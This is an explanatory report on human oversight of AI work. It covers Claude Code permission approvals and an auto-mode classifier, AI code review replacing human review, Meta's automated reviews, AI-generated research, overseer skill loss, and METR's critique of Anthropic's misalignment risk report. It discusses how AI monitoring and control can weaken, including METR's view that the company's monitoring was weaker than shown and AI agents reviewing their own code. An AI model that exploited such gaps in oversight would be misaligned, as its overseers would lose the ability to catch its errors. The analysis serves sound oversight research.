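Developers also decide whether an agent may take an action at all, such as running a command that deletes files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

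Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops. Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, though experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt.

Anthropic also looked at 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Platforms have mostly tried to do the reverse, sending their harder cases to people. The estimates are rough because Claude classified the calls and often couldn't see how a customer's whole system worked.

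In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated approval the default for many Claude Code users. In this "auto mode", a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, which suggested that many were clicking without reading.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers respond to permission requests during a coding session, and partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas a classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

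People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. The result also comes from the company that sells the product, and it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Refusing an obviously dangerous command also isn't much like finding a subtle fault in 500 lines of code, and people might be better or worse at that.

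This is close to what Meta did with moderation. Anthropic and Meta each ran their own tests, found that software made fewer mistakes than people, and let it make more of the decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Unlike someone posting on Facebook, a Claude Code user can also turn off the automated decisions.

The 97% approval rate may reflect how Anthropic asked for permission as much as how careful people are. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives them a real choice about what the agent will do, whereas repeated requests to run routine commands mostly interrupt them.

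### AI reviewers

AI review at first added scrutiny at Anthropic. Code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and many pull requests got only a quick look. After the company began using a team of AI agents to review nearly every pull request, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

The Claude Code team then stopped requiring human review of some files. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that people had reviewed everything at first, and that the team chose these files over more than six months, as it found that the AI reviewer was catching every issue in them. People still review all changes to the core of the product. Wu said the team was trying to reach a point where "humans don't need to be in the loop".

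When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests that future AI reviewers must pass, which is a more careful version of what platforms did. But these tests can include only faults that somebody has noticed. If the AI reviewer and the team both miss a security flaw and nobody exploits it, the record will show that the reviewer caught everything.

Losing human review also matters more if people understand less of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of it. Few people understand all of any large program, but in the past a person had usually written each part.

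AI review has worked less well in public projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests. Developers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. This doesn't prove that AI review made the outcome worse, because people may not bother to review changes they don't want. But the study also found that many AI reviewers produced mostly unhelpful comments.

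It is harder to tell how many companies rely on AI review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations used AI agents to review code the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. If the figure is roughly right, agents at many companies may miss the same kinds of errors in review that they make when writing code.

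### Product reviews at Meta

Meta began automating its privacy and risk reviews of new features in 2025, when people were still reviewing many posts. Language models took over about half of its human review requests for posts only in 2026. Product changes are much harder to assess than most posts, so Meta started automating the harder task before it had finished automating the easier one, and the difficulty of the work did not protect the people who did it.

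Meta's major incidents rose afterward, but this is not a clear test of the automated reviews because its agents were also writing much more code. A feature that collects too much personal data may also never appear in a count of incidents, since it can work exactly as its developers intended. Users may not know that a new feature misuses their data, or that it was reviewed at all, whereas someone whose post disappears can at least complain.

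### Research that AI produces

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the least total length or cost. It gives a method for finding them that uses no randomness and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

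AI replaced people here as the source of the ideas, but people still did the checking. They probably also understood the result well, because it is hard to simplify an argument without following it. For the Riemann proof, programs did the checking, confirming millions of lines that probably nobody has read in full.

Checking this thorough is probably not typical. The problem was famous, and the authors were experts who were putting their names to the result. Much AI-produced research will interest fewer people, and an error in it will harm its authors less. Peer review is also under strain. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. It also cites evidence that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. A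 reviewer can often expose an invented reference by searching for its title, so nobody seems to have checked these.

The amount of work to review is also growing. Researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background, and in 2026 a major preprint server limited each person to two submissions a month. *Flow-by-Flow* shows why hiring more reviewers may not help for long. If the work grows by 30% a year, twice as many reviewers would fall behind only 2.6 years later.

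None of these figures measures the share of AI-produced results that a person has verified, and human reviewers of research never checked everything. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for reading the code behind an analysis. One said that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

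The scientists didn't always check such claims themselves. According to two comments about one paper, the scientist had used Claude Code to check whether the AI's criticism was valid. One of the two criticisms had come from a Claude model.

AI review can be very effective at catching errors that people already know to look for. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in changes to scientific code. Automated checks stopped 18, and an AI reviewer rejected 46 of the remaining 47. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes without a planted defect, although most of its objections identified real weaknesses. The experiment didn't compare the AI with human reviewers, so it can't show whether a laboratory would lose anything by relying on the AI.

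### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People need knowledge of the task, and awareness of what the agent is doing, to notice its mistakes.
2. People keep that knowledge by doing the task themselves.
3. The more an agent does, the less they practise and the less closely they follow the work.
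4. They therefore become worse at noticing mistakes as they hand over more of the work.

The evidence about agents mostly concerns attention. Developers report getting tired of approving requests and feeling distant from code they have to review. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests. But someone who approves a dangerous command after 50 requests may do better after a night's sleep, so the evidence doesn't show that people lose skills.

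Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mainly from research on older automation and other uses of AI. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper on operators of automated industrial systems, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay evidence falls well short of showing that an experienced engineer forgets how to find faults. Researchers could test this directly by following developers for several years and regularly asking them to find planted faults without AI.

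The argument is nevertheless more plausible for code than for moderation. Developers learn to judge code largely by writing it, whereas moderators learn to judge posts by reviewing them. Developers who have agents write their code can therefore become worse at reviewing it, even if they still review every change.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to assess, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that people must follow as they happen, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more often is some evidence of adaptation, though it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

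Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and suggest letting people review related actions in batches and planting known errors to check that reviewers are paying attention. But they warn that an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer, and that a better interface alone can't fully solve approval fatigue in long sessions. Still, people reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests that design could make a large difference.

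The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that some failures are unavoidable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs. This is convincing for current systems but less so for all future ones, whose makers might find better ways to train and test them.

### Scrutiny from outside

The EU's public database of moderation decisions has serious flaws, but researchers used it to discover that Meta had described its own automation inconsistently. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require software companies to publish a record of whether a person reviewed each code change, and its right of appeal doesn't cover faulty code.

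Outside scrutiny of AI companies often depends on what they choose to share. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed in the report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people don't want) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

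METR could not establish that the models were safe in themselves. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This limitation is serious because the main reason for reassurance will disappear as models become more capable.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A database of decisions might never have revealed this. But METR's review covered one company at one time, while the EU's database covers every large platform and lets researchers look for changes from year to year.

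### Where the two courses match and differ

The review of AI work resembles the history of moderation in several ways:

- The amount to review has grown faster than the number of reviewers, and companies have responded with automated review.
- Companies have relied heavily on their own tests when deciding that software can replace people.
- They have tended to keep people for the decisions they consider most serious, such as appeals over disabled accounts at Meta and changes to the core of Claude Code.

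There are also important differences:

- Meta gave work that moderators had been doing to software. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review spread quickly but each reviewer's workload doubled.
- Public software projects went from leaving most agents' changes unreviewed to reviewing nearly all of them. YouTube's partial return to human moderators in 2020 is the nearest equivalent on a platform.
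- The person reviewing AI-written code is often the one who asked for it. They know what they wanted, but they may also be in a hurry to finish.
- Platforms mostly send harder posts to people, whereas people seem to be less involved in agents' actions when the task is complex.
- Reviewing posts doesn't depend on being able to write them, but people may become worse at reviewing code if they stop writing it.
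- Outsiders can count moderation decisions and users can appeal against them, while scrutiny of AI work depends much more on what companies agree to show.
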